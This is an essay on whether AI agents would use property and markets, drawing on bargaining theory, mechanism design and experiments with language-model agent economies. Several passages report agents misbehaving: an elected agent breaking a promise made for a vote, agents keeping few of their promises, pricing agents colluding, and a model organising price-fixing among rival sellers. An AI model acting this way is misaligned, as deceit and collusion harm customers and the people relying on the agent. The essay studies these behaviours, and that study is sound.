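AIs could all respect one another's property and still waste much of it. One AI might keep a dam that another could use better, or charge for a program that costs nothing to copy. Economists measure this waste by comparing the gains an arrangement achieves with the most that someone who knew every agent's valuations could achieve. If a machine is worth 30 to its owner and 50 to another AI, transferring it creates a gain of 20, whatever the price. An arrangement that achieves 95% of all such gains is near-optimal by this measure.

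The measure counts gains in money, so a rich AI's wants weigh more than a poor farmer's, and it doesn't account for how the parties divide the gains. Under the welfare theorem, competitive markets would score 100%, but only if no trader is large enough to move prices. A market with one seller and one buyer is about as far from that condition as possible.

### One seller and one buyer

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied trade between a seller and a buyer who each know only what the item is worth to themselves. Suppose the item is a machine, and both values lie between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. If the machine changed hands whenever the buyer valued it more, the average gain would be 1/6, including the half of cases with no gain.

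Myerson and Satterthwaite looked for the best rules for such a sale under two restrictions. Trade is voluntary, so no trader who knows its own value may expect to lose by taking part. The seller must also receive only what the buyer pays, with no outside subsidy. Under the best such rules, the machine changes hands only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. These rules produce an average gain of 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6.

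A bargaining game achieves this. Each side writes down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. A seller who values the machine at 0.3 therefore asks for 0.45. A buyer who values it at 0.5 offers only about 0.42, so they don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of 0.4. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail this way, but these are the trades with the least to gain.

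No other rules do better, because it is expensive to keep traders honest. A buyer who values the machine at 0.9 could pretend to value it at 0.6. If the rules let buyers at 0.6 trade, they must leave every buyer above 0.6 slightly better off, or those buyers would pretend. Buyers above 0.6 make up 0.4 of all buyers, and in general each trade with a buyer at *b* uses up 1 − *b* on average for this purpose. Each trade with a seller at *s* likewise uses up *s*, because sellers with lower values could pretend to have higher ones. The gains from trade have to pay for both, so on average over all completed trades

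*b* − *s* ≥ (1 − *b*) + *s*.

The two values must therefore differ by at least 1/2 on average. If the traders made every worthwhile trade, the average difference would be only 1/3. Leaving out the trades with a difference below 1/4 raises the average to exactly 1/2.

An outsider could make full efficiency possible with a subsidy, but it would have to average at least 1/6 for each pair of traders, which is as much as the trades are worth. Simpler rules realise smaller shares of the gains in the same example:

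| Rules for selling the machine | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|
| A broker sets both prices for its own profit | 50% |
| The price is always ½ | 75% |
| One side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer | 75% |
| The best voluntary, self-financing rules | 84% |

The broker does worst because it profits by restricting trade. If AIs could trade only through a platform that one of them controlled, they might lose more from the platform's restrictions than from their own secrecy.

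Coase's result that efficiency doesn't depend on who owns an asset first assumes costless bargaining, but *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) treats private information as a fundamental transaction cost. In the example, the first owner should keep the machine in half of all cases but keeps it in 72% of them. *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* (McKelvey and Page, 2000) found the same bias towards the status quo in a wider class of bargaining problems.

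### Other values and larger markets

The 84% depends on every value being equally likely. If the seller's value is always 1 or 4 and the buyer's always 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 realises all the gains. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best voluntary, self-financing rules always realise at least half of the possible gains, and in some cases no more than half. Economists had previously known only that the worst case lay between about 32% and 74%.

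Guarantees improve under some assumptions about how values are distributed. *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2026) puts the worst case at about 72.5% if the fraction of remaining buyers lost to a small price rise never falls as the price goes up. If each side has only two possible values, the worst case is 8/9, or about 89%.

McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that even a single fixed price loses at most half of the gains from trade when the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

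Competition can shrink the loss quickly. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) report in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* that six sellers and six buyers can realise 99.31% of the gains from trade when each trader wants one unit and values are again evenly spread. AIs trading thousands of identical chips would therefore lose almost nothing to private information, but they could lose much more over a dam that only two of them wanted.

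### If AIs could prove their values

If two AIs could each prove what the machine was worth to them, they could trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's value was higher, and they would realise the whole 1/6. Proof by one side would be enough. If the seller proved that the machine was worth 0.3 to it and accepted that price, every buyer with a higher value would buy. But the seller would gain nothing, so it would rather keep its value secret.

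The owner's value might not stay secret, because an owner with a high value can justify a high price by proving it. Buyers would then suspect that owners who offered no proof had low values. The AIs could also have a trusted program read both values and announce only whether to trade and at what price. However, an AI might rearrange its plans before the inspection so that it really did need the machine badly.

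Inspectable minds or code could therefore help markets as well as the alternatives to them, which would leave AIs less to gain from merging.

### Shared ownership

Private information also does less harm when nobody owns all of an asset. Cramton and colleagues designed a bidding game for partners who each own a share. If two partners own equal shares of a machine, each submits a bid, and the higher bidder takes the whole machine and pays the other the difference between the bids. If values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, each partner does best to bid half the square of its value. A partner with value 0.9 bids 0.405 and one with value 0.2 bids 0.02, so the first pays the second 0.385 for a half share worth 0.45 to the first and 0.1 to the second.

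The machine always goes to the partner that values it more, so the partners get all of the possible gain, which is again 1/6 on average. A partner can lose in a particular case, such as when the values are 0.8 and 0.6 and the second partner receives only 0.14 for a half it values at 0.3. But before it sees the other's bid, each partner expects to gain by taking part.

A sole owner knows it will be the seller, so it has a reason to overstate how much it values the asset. A half-owner doesn't know whether it will buy or sell. If it overstates its valuation, it may have to buy the other half for too much, and if it understates its valuation, it may have to sell its own half for too little.

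The shares don't have to be equal, although Cramton and colleagues add side payments before the bidding to compensate large owners. With two partners and evenly spread values, full efficiency is possible as long as neither owns more than about 79%. With 200 partners, the largest share can be up to 88%. Full efficiency is never possible when one partner owns everything.

This matters most for resources that have no owner yet. The US Federal Communications Commission once proposed to hand out mobile telephone licences by lottery. Cramton and colleagues calculated that the applicants would do better to join together, own a licence in equal shares and bid for it among themselves. A lottery makes one applicant the sole owner, and resale can't fully undo the resulting inefficiency. AIs dividing up asteroids might likewise do better to start with shares in each asteroid than to draw lots for whole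 ones.

Sharing has a disadvantage while the partnership lasts. Suppose one of two equal partners could spend 6 on a repair that adds 10 to the machine's value. It would get only half of that, 5, so it wouldn't make the repair unless the other partner helped to pay. A sole owner would make the repair because it would get the full 10.

### Taxing owners at prices they set

*Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2017) proposes another way to stop owners from holding out for too much. Each owner announces a price for its property, pays a yearly tax on that price, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. The tax discourages owners from setting the price too high, and if they set it too low, they may have to sell for less than the property is worth to them.

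Take an AI whose data centre is worth 60 to it. Each year there is a 20% chance that an interested buyer appears, and the data centre is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to that buyer. If the owner considers one year at a time and pays the tax whether or not it sells, it does best to set these prices:

| Yearly tax | Owner's price | Chance of a sale | Average gain lost each year |
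|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 80 | 4% | 0.4 |
| **4%** | 70 | 6% | 0.1 |
| **8%** | 60 | 8% | 0 |
| **10%** | 55 | 9% | 0.025 |

At 8%, the tax rate equals the chance of selling at an honest price, so the owner gains nothing by asking for more or less than 60. A 4% tax would remove three quarters of the loss. But the same rate doesn't suit every owner. An owner who valued the data centre at 80 would respond to an 8% tax by asking for 70, and might then have to sell to a buyer who valued it at only 75.

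The tax also discourages investment. An upgrade that costs 9 and makes the data centre worth 10 more to everyone produces a gain of 1. But the owner would then raise the data centre's price by 10 and pay another 0.8 a year in tax at the 8% rate. The extra tax would exceed the gain before the end of the second year.

Posner and Weyl weigh these losses against the gains from better allocation and suggest a tax rate of 5 to 10% a year for most assets. In a 2016 draft, *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly*, they expected the best rate to rise as information technology improved. AIs that searched constantly for things to buy might raise it further. If the chance of an interested buyer doubled to 40%, the data centre's owner would set an honest price only at a tax of 16%, which would discourage many more upgrades.

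The Cato Institute's *Radical Markets*, a review of the book in which Posner and Weyl developed this proposal, counters that most houses and cars have close substitutes, so their owners have little monopoly power. It also strongly objects to forced sales. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Should we move to self-assessed property taxation?* (2017), suggests that when people would demand much more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it, the tax would hold them to the lower amount.

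In *Property Attachments* (2019), the legal scholar Lee Anne Fennell criticises the idea of putting everyone's belongings permanently up for sale. But she has also criticised the existing system, arguing that perpetual ownership lets landowners block better uses of urban land. *In Defense of the Fee Simple* (2025) defends ordinary land ownership against Fennell, Posner and Weyl.

AIs might feel no attachment to their belongings, but they would still own things that work only together. If an AI priced its cooling plant separately, a rival could buy it and shut down the whole data centre. The owner could set one price for everything, but then a buyer who needed only the cooling plant would have to buy the rest too. An AI that could run on only one set of machines would have to include the value of its survival in their price, and pay tax on that price every year. People who wanted to keep their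 homes among much richer AIs would have a similar problem.

### Goods that everyone can use at once

Keeping others from using software is wasteful. Suppose 100 AIs could use a program that costs nothing to copy, and that its value to them ranges evenly from 0 to 10, for a total of 500. If the owner must charge everyone the same price, it earns the most by charging 5. Half of the AIs then buy the program, which earns the owner 250 and is worth 375 in total to the buyers. The other 125 is lost because the remaining AIs go without the program.

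If the program costs 200 to write, ownership yields a net gain of 175 out of a possible 300, or 58%. If it costs 300, no AI will write it for sale, because it could earn at most 250. The share is then zero, although the program would have been worth 200 more than it cost. Knowledge has the same features, and for AIs it might include skills that one AI could copy from another.

An owner that could verify what the program was worth to each AI could charge each a different price. Every AI would then use it, and sales would pay for any program worth writing, though the owner would take most of the gain. Abolishing ownership of software would also let every AI use existing programs, but AIs with separate goals would need another way to pay for new ones, such as a common fund.

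A common fund faces the usual difficulty with public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they pay. Suppose ten AIs could build a shield against solar storms for 20, and it would be worth 3 to each of them. If they all know this, they can sign a contract to build it only if each pays 2. None would refuse, because refusing would end the project. But if each AI knows only what the shield is worth to itself, one could claim that it is worth only 1 and ask to pay less. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that Jean-Jacques Laffont and Eric Maskin had already found that efficiency and voluntary participation may be incompatible for public goods. Compulsory payments would avoid the problem, but some AIs would have to pay for things they don't want.

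Harm to others causes similar problems. Suppose a data centre warms a river, which costs 1,000 farms $1 a year each. A cooling tower would prevent this for $600 a year, so it is worth building. If the data centre has the right to warm the river, the farmers must raise the $600 together, and each hopes that the others will pay. If every farmer has a right to cool water, the data centre will build the tower. But it would have to build the tower even at $5,000 a year, which is more than the harm it would prevent, unless all 1,000 farmers agreed to accept compensation. A tax equal to the harm gives the data centre the right incentive at either price, provided somebody can find out how much harm it does.

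Bidding can help a group decide which of several places should bear a harm. Cramton and colleagues mention towns that jointly need a dump for hazardous waste. If the towns are equally responsible for providing a site, they can bid over who will host it. The town that minds least takes the waste, and the others compensate it.

### Rules designed by machines

AIs might also find better rules than people have found. In 2002 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm turned the design of a mechanism into an optimisation problem for a computer. Their method worked on small problems but became impractical on large ones, and its solution could be a huge table of numbers. Later researchers trained neural networks, such as RegretNet, to design auctions, but people found it hard to understand the rules the networks learned.

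*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) studied redistribution rather than auctions. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players and voters, then trained a second system to find a redistribution rule those imitations would vote for. In elections among real people, the rule won a majority against rules that humans had designed.

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) studied a harder problem in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*. In each round, a rule divided resources from a common pool among four players, who could keep their share or return some of it to the pool, where it grew. When shares were equal, players tended to keep too much and the pool usually ran out. When shares were proportional to what players had returned, some players received less and less until they dropped out, and no game ended with all four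 still active.

The learned rule gave out more when the pool was full, and it temporarily cut the shares of players who returned little. Players together earned about two and a half times as much under it as under the proportional rule, the best of the three human designs tested, and their earnings were more equal. Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitated the learned one. It did about as well, and players liked it better.

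This is a large improvement, but only over weak alternatives. Unlike villagers who share a pasture, the players couldn't talk to or punish one another. Koster and colleagues also didn't compare the learned rule with dividing the pool into private shares, so their result doesn't show that a planner would do better than private property.

More recent work has mostly matched human designs or made them easier to understand. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Guo and Conitzer had language models write auction rules as code. Another program corrected any rule under which bidders could gain by lying, and the models then tried to improve on the rules that scored best. In special cases they rediscovered the auction that economist Roger Myerson designed in 1981 to earn the seller as much as possible. The researchers describe the results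 as competitive with earlier methods and easier to read. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) reduces a learned planner for overlapping resource pools to two simpler rules, which protect poorly connected members from poverty and keep the best connected from accumulating too much.

AI has also helped to find the limits of existing rules. One simple way to arrange a sale is to toss a coin to decide which side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Economists once guessed that this would always realise at least half of the possible gains, until researchers found a case where it realised about 49.5%. In *A New Lower Bound for the Random Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found a case where it realises only 48.2%, using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites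 programs. AlphaEvolve didn't find a better rule. According to *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026), another researcher has since found cases where the coin toss realises just above 46%.

Some new mechanisms suit goods that only AIs would trade. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes an auction in which several language models write one text together. For each word or part of a word, every model submits a bid and the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations. The auction uses these to produce one set of probabilities and set each model's payment. Each model can therefore pay for influence over the text without any of them owning it.

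### An auction with equal budgets

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a market for AI agents that act on behalf of people. Every user's agent would receive the same amount of a special currency and bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority in a queue. The scheme follows the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that a fair division should pass an "envy test", meaning that nobody should prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

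For example, suppose two agents have 100 credits each. Computing time is worth 70 credits to the first and 50 to the second, while a dataset is worth 40 to the first and 60 to the second. At prices of 60 for the computing time and 50 for the dataset, the first agent buys the computing time and has 40 credits left, and the second buys the dataset and has 50 left. Each values its own purchase and remaining credits at 110 and the other's at 90, so neither envies the other.

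Tomašev and colleagues see several difficulties. More capable agents may bid more cleverly even with equal budgets, and people without agents would have no say in the auction. Fairness can also reduce total gains, which economists call the *price of fairness*. The scheme is a proposal, and no experiments show how large that loss would be. Somebody would also have to issue the currency and prevent users from collecting many budgets by running many agents.

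### Replacing property or redesigning it

Most of these alternatives change only parts of property rights. Partners in a shared machine still own their shares and can sell them. Under Posner and Weyl's tax, an owner can still use its data centre and keep others out, but it can't refuse to sell at the price it has named. Hanson's *Between Property and Liability*, on Overcoming Bias, places the tax between ordinary property, which nobody may take without the owner's consent, and a weaker right that entitles the owner only to compensation. Tomašev and colleagues' agents start with equal budgets, but they still own their credits and the computing time they buy.

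Koster and colleagues' planner comes closer to replacing property, because a program decides how much each player may take from the pool. But players still own whatever they keep. Free software removes ownership of copies, though AIs would still need rules about who could use the computers that run them.

AIs would therefore have stronger reasons to modify property in some places than to abolish it everywhere. When many traders exchange identical chips, no alternative could improve much on trade, which already realises nearly all the possible gains. But if a dam has two possible users, it might be worth having them own it in shares, and if everybody could use a program, it might be worth having AIs pay for it together and give it away.

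These changes also require an authority, which ordinary property can sometimes work without. Two AIs can respect a boundary without one because each would suffer from a fight. But a forced sale requires someone who can make the owner hand over its data centre, and a common fund requires someone who can collect the money. AIs without an authority they all trusted might keep ordinary private property even if they all knew of a better arrangement.

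## What AI agents with separate goals do in experiments

Most simulated economies assign each AI agent a role at the start, such as buyer or seller. An agent that trades may just be following those instructions, so these experiments can't show whether agents would begin to trade by themselves. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) assigned no such roles. They gave language-model agents ways to work, talk, vote and hand over resources, but no advice on how to use them.

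### Whether agents trade without being told to

Each world had six identical agents and lasted up to 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day, and used 0.08 each time it called its language model, so without new energy it would last less than 13 days. An agent that ran out was permanently eliminated. New energy came only from three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and only one agent could work on each.

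Zhang and Shang also ran one world without puzzles, where an elected leader chose packs of resources from a public supply. The agents sent 83 messages, and their leaders chose eight packs, seven of them the largest on offer. But no agent gave energy to another. Zhang and Shang conclude that money, communication, government and a way to transfer things weren't enough to start trade without production.

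This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single world. Identical agents holding the same good also have nothing to swap. And all six agents still had energy when they dropped out. They had reached a separate limit on model calls, so a gift of energy wouldn't have kept any of them going.

The main comparison used 12 worlds with puzzles, half run on GPT models and half on DeepSeek. Agents made 86 transfers in ten of these worlds and none in the other two. They transferred 135 units in total, about 14% of the 944 they earned from puzzles. Of the 34 transfers to agents that couldn't pay the next day's charge, 32 gave them enough to pay it. Zhang and Shang also counted 18 loans, where the agents mentioned a debt and the borrower repaid it within a day.

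Much of this looks more like hunters sharing meat than like a market. At most three agents could get a puzzle on a given day, and some attempts failed, so incomes were uneven and a small gift could save an agent that was short.

The software protected every agent's balance, so agents could not take each other's energy and never had to decide whether to respect property. The experiment therefore tests how agents trade when their property is already secure.

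In six of the 12 worlds, the agents elected one of themselves to assign the puzzles. In the other six, they also held an election, but the winner got only a title and the software assigned puzzles at random. Control over the assignments led to political bargaining. One candidate offered another agent a puzzle in return for its vote, won, and gave the puzzles to others. It later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it."

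Elected allocators gave themselves more of the work, and inequality was 0.085 higher on a scale that runs from 0 towards 1. But work went unassigned on 2.7 fewer days, and the longest time any agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter. So even self-interested planners did better than chance in some ways. This doesn't show that agents prefer planning to markets, because the software set up the office and the elections.

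Zhang and Shang then changed one feature at a time, testing each change in four worlds. Replacing political words with neutral symbols or removing the instruction to survive made little difference. But when running out of energy no longer had any effect, transfers fell from 41 in the matching worlds to 1. Promises of puzzles rose from 9 to 36, although agents kept only 9 of the 36.

The averages combine very different results from different models. The GPT worlds account for 39 of the 40 lost transfers, and the DeepSeek worlds for all 27 additional promises. With only two worlds per model in each comparison, it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the rules and how much to the tendencies of one model.

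### How well agents use a market they are given

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) set up a market with four buyers, who valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers, whose costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. The total gain is largest when the top three buyers trade with the three cheapest sellers, which yields 70 + 45 + 5 = 120. Each agent knew only its own value or cost and the results of earlier rounds. Four models from 2025 played under five sets of rules, in ten markets of five rounds each.

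| Rules | Share of possible gains | Trades per round (best: 3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Call market**: all send sealed offers, and a program matches them | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| **Continuous auction**: agents arrive one by one and accept an offer, post one or pass | 71.5% | 2.42 |
| **Posted offers**: sellers name prices, and each buyer picks a seller | 66.5% | 1.52 |
| **Posted bids**: buyers name prices, and each seller picks a buyer | 66.2% | 1.41 |
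| **Bargaining**: random pairs each name a price once | 56.4% | 1.91 |

The call market probably does best because the program matches buyers with sellers, and an agent only has to give a rough price it would accept. With posted offers, buyers choose at the same time and each seller has one item, so if two buyers choose the same cheap seller, only one can get the item.

Bad matching explains only part of the loss in bargaining. If every agent had named its true value or cost, random pairs would have realised 101 of the 120 points on average, or 84%. The agents realised about 68. They lost 19 points to bad matching and another 34 because they asked for too much or offered too little.

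Agents may also need less intelligence to trade well than the results suggest. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder ran continuous auctions among programs that made random offers and could not trade at a loss. The programs realised nearly all the possible gains. Chupilkin's agents could each act only once a round, so the comparison isn't exact, but good rules can make up for a trader's lack of intelligence. A capable model can also trade badly under poor rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash realised 100% of the gains in the call market but 35.2% in the continuous auction.

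Finding a trading partner gets harder in bigger markets. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers had 100 AI agents shop on behalf of customers among 300 agents that represented businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool led them to suitable businesses, but they did worse when they had to search for themselves. Agents tended to take the first acceptable offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as quality. If AIs traded like this, businesses would have a reason to spend on faster replies instead of better products.

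In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought, sold and haggled over real goods on behalf of 69 employees, completing 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Agents running a stronger model got better terms, and the people with weaker agents didn't notice. A market can therefore help everyone and still steadily shift wealth towards whoever has the best negotiator, which would matter a great deal to humans trading with much more capable AIs.

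Anthropic's earlier *Project Vend* (2025) put one Claude model in charge of a small office shop. The model sold metal cubes below cost, let customers talk it into discounts and lost money. The shop did better in a second phase, with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures. Its customers were people, so the trial is better evidence of whether an AI can run a business than of how AIs would deal with each other.

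### A town where the money stopped moving

Hayek's argument for markets requires prices to respond when conditions change. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulated town where prices hardly responded. One hundred agents lived in a copy of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 businesses and 3,981 priced menu items. They worked, shopped and sometimes owned a business. The software tracked every rupee.

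One experiment compared simulated towns that received one tourist every two hours with towns that received six every hour. Over two simulated weeks, the extra tourists multiplied business revenue by 4.62. 50% more businesses made sales, and each earned about three times as much. But total wages rose by only 3%, which could have been due to chance, so wages' share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%. Owners changed the prices of about 0.3% of menu items in both cases.

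In another test, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each. Thirteen days later, they still had 96.7% of the money. Regmi and colleagues estimate that agents spent 3 to 4% of the gift, while people typically spend 20 to 50% of such a windfall. One of the studies behind the human figure measured spending over about three months, so the agents' shorter test period may explain part of the gap.

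Prices seem to have stayed fixed mainly because owners rarely thought of changing them. Agents used the price tool about 18 times in some 28,000 actions per run. Regmi and colleagues accept that the ready-made menus also contributed, and they didn't test whether a simple reminder would have helped. Two weeks is also a short time for wages and menu prices to change. A human café owner might wait longer before printing a new menu, even in a very good season.

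An agent's starting wealth predicted its final wealth less well in longer runs. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.96 after two weeks, 0.83 after 12 weeks (in four runs) and 0.75 after 26 weeks. Only one of the 91 runs lasted 26 weeks, but the decline suggests that experiments that stop after a few days or rounds may give misleading results.

The agents also failed to notice obstacles. About 97% of their invitations to talk failed, mostly because the software limited how many conversations an agent could be in. They got thousands of notices about this limit but kept inviting each other. This matters because groups of students managed to switch from stealing to trading by talking. However, the town ran on quite small models, and stronger ones might well set prices more actively. Replacing one small model with another changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured, whereas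 removing the agents' memory had no clear effect on any economic outcome.

### Why pricing agents collude

Sellers can also coordinate too well. Suppose two AIs make identical batteries at a cost of 2 each, and customers buy 10 − *P* batteries at a price of *P*. If the AIs undercut each other until the price reaches 2, they sell 8 batteries between them and make no profit, while customers gain 32 in total. If both charge 6, they sell 4 batteries between them and make a profit of 8 each, while customers gain only 8. Collusion therefore cuts the combined gain of sellers and customers by a quarter, from 32 to 24.

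One AI could charge slightly less than 6 and take nearly the whole profit of 16. But if the other then sells at cost in every later round, the first gains about 8 once and loses 8 in each of those rounds. Patient sellers can therefore keep the price high without signing a contract or communicating, for the same reason that repeated trade can keep the peace in Salib and Goldstein's model.

Several experiments have found AI agents with separate goals coordinating. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Emilio Calvano and colleagues, 2020) studied simple programs that learned to set prices by trial and error. The programs learned to charge more than competitive prices. If one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually raised them again.

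Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer got a similar result with language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Nobody told the agents to collude, but they soon set high prices, and apparently harmless changes in their instructions raised or lowered those prices. The agents' written plans included concerns about starting a price war. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Ryan Lin and colleagues let agents sell several goods, and the agents divided the market by specialising in different ones. More recently, the AI company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to make money, organised price-fixing among rival vending machines in a simulation.

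Dividing a market resembles dividing land. Each seller leaves the other's customers alone because the other would retaliate, and no court enforces the arrangement. Collusion is some evidence for the stability claim, that agents can keep to boundaries out of self-interest, but it counts against the claim that their arrangements will be efficient.

These experiments aren't evidence that AIs would choose markets, because the software makes each agent a seller, supplies the customers, delivers the payments and prevents theft. The agents can't merge or run a joint factory. They can only choose prices or quantities, so any cooperation has to happen through the market. If they had been able to merge, they might have done so, since a single firm could charge 6 without risking a price war.

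### Thresholds in coordination

If agents became much better at working together, they might need fewer markets. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, an essay for Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that large economic changes depend on thresholds in coordination as well as on each AI's skill. Their technical paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), explains how such a threshold could arise.

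In the paper's main example, a firm's output per worker depends on its workers' skill and on a coordination score, *c*. Dividing up the work makes small firms more productive as they grow, but this gain levels off. After that, *c* decides whether growth helps or hurts. With *c* at 0.75, output per worker roughly halves each time the firm becomes 16 times as large. With *c* at 1.25, it roughly doubles. The most productive size for a firm is

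1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1.

The best firm size is then 6 workers when *c* is 0.75, 16 or 17 when it is 0.9, and 174 when it is 0.99. When *c* is 1 or more, a larger firm is always more productive. Doubling skill would double output but leave the best size unchanged. An economy could therefore look much the same for years while AIs became more skilled, and then change quickly once *c* passed 1.

Above the threshold, one giant AI firm would supply any large enough market. Human and mixed firms could survive in small markets, where a giant would have too few customers to benefit from its size. Imas and colleagues think current AIs are below the threshold, and cite trials in which teams of language-model agents failed 41 to 87% of their tasks.

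They stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts, and call their formula a little ad hoc. The threshold at exactly 1 depends on coordination working the same way at every size. If *c* fell as a firm became enormous, perhaps because its managers could no longer check what was happening, there would again be a best size.

The model also covers little of how AIs would deal with one another across firms. Its coordination score measures how well workers cooperate inside a firm, whereas Chupilkin's and Microsoft's agents had trouble finding partners in a market. Better communication could reduce both problems, as Coase said of the telephone. Imas and colleagues mention a proposal by Shahidi and colleagues that AI agents might remove much of the work of searching and contracting, which would favour buying from outside suppliers over doing the work in-house. Even the giant firm in the model sells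 its products to customers, so its dealings with them would still rely on property and trade.

### Imitation or invention

The main weakness of these experiments is that language models learn from the accumulated output of human social thinking, as *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) notes, and this output includes writing on economics and law. An agent that lends energy to a neighbour may have worked out that lending benefits it, or it may be imitating behaviour described in its training text.

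When Zhang and Shang replaced words like "leader" with neutral labels, the agents still competed for office, so those words alone didn't cause the behavior. But the agents could still recognise a vote or a loan by how it worked. Transfers fell sharply when energy lost its effect, which shows that the agents responded to consequences, though they could also have learned from human writing that there is no point in borrowing something useless.

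The agents also don't copy people very closely. In experiments with human traders, posted offers usually favour the sellers, who can keep prices high. In Chupilkin's experiment, sellers set prices so low that buyers got 84% of the gains, and when buyers posted the prices, sellers got 86%. The agents in Pokhara saved far more than people do. These differences could come from a model's training to be agreeable or from poor judgment, so they aren't evidence of invention either.

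Older experiments avoid the problem by using agents that were not trained on text. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and repeats the ones that earn rewards. VentureBeat's *DeepMind technique encourages AI players to cooperate in zero-sum games* (2020) describes a game where each player has chips of its own colour and on each turn must give one away or throw it out. The players who end with the most chips share a prize of 1. Two players who gave each other chips could win half each, but each could also gain by accepting a chip and giving nothing back. The agents mostly did not exchange chips, and three-way draws left them with a third each. DeepMind's researchers then proposed contracts that the game would enforce whenever two players made matching offers.

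Two years later, Michael Johanson and colleagues at DeepMind reported more success in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their agents learned to grow and exchange apples and bananas, and the rate of exchange shifted with supply and demand. Some became merchants who bought fruit where it was plentiful and carried it to where it was scarce. Like Calvano's pricing programs, these agents had read nothing, so agents can discover prices, trade routes and collusion without human examples. But Johanson and colleagues had built offers and exchanges into the simulated world, so the agents didn't have to invent barter.

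Cooperation can also come from rewards in training, rather than from imitation or invention. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents and encourages them to pursue objectives together. Agents trained this way may cooperate with strangers simply because cooperation was rewarded before.

Why today's agents trade affects what advanced AIs are likely to do. If they trade out of habit, near-term AIs may well adopt markets, as Assadi expects them to do by entering the human economy. But that habit could disappear as AIs are trained more on results and less on human text. If agents trade because it helps them achieve their goals, more capable ones should keep trading for as long as it does.

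A better experiment would use a world where agents could hold, use and grab objects and exchange messages, but had no command for buying or transferring. They would be able to take things from one another, so ownership would exist only if they chose to respect it. The researchers would describe everything in invented words and run two versions that differ only in payoffs. Suppose two agents share the world with one machine:

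| | Day's output if the machine has just changed hands | Day's output if it has not |
|---|---|---|
| **First world** | 2 | 10 |
| **Second world** | 10 | 2 |

In the first world, the agents produce the most if whoever has the machine keeps it. In the second, they produce the most if they pass it back and forth every day, which would yield about 1,000 over 100 days instead of about 200. Agents that respect possession out of habit would leave the machine where it was in both worlds, while agents that respond to payoffs would keep it in the first and pass it on in the second.

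The researchers could then compare ordinary language models with a reinforcement learner trained without text and a language model trained on text that excludes economics, law and any mention of trade. If all three kinds of agent respected possession of the machine in the first world and took turns with it in the second, ownership would not depend on human examples. If only the ordinary models respected possession in the first world, they probably learned to do so from people.

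Such a filter would be hard to build, because people buy and sell things even in children's stories. Removing so much text could also make a model worse at everything, so a fair test would need a comparison model trained with the same amount of text removed at random. It would also need many separate worlds for each kind of agent, since agents in the same world influence one another and a single agreement can determine how all of them behave.

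## Whether programs with one owner are coordinated by markets or by instructions

The agents in most of those experiments had separate interests, but with most working software, one company owns both the programs and the computers they run on. Such a company can let its programs bid for computing time or assign it to them. This is the choice between markets and instructions that Coase described for firms, and engineers have faced it since the 1960s. Their decisions are evidence of what benefits markets have when no owner needs protection from another.

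### Markets between programs

Mark Miller and Eric Drexler made an early case for markets in *Markets and Computation* (1988). They noted that computing was becoming less centralised, and suggested that trade and prices could combine many parties' local decisions into behaviour that worked well for the whole system. They called their proposal agoric computing, after the Greek word for a marketplace.

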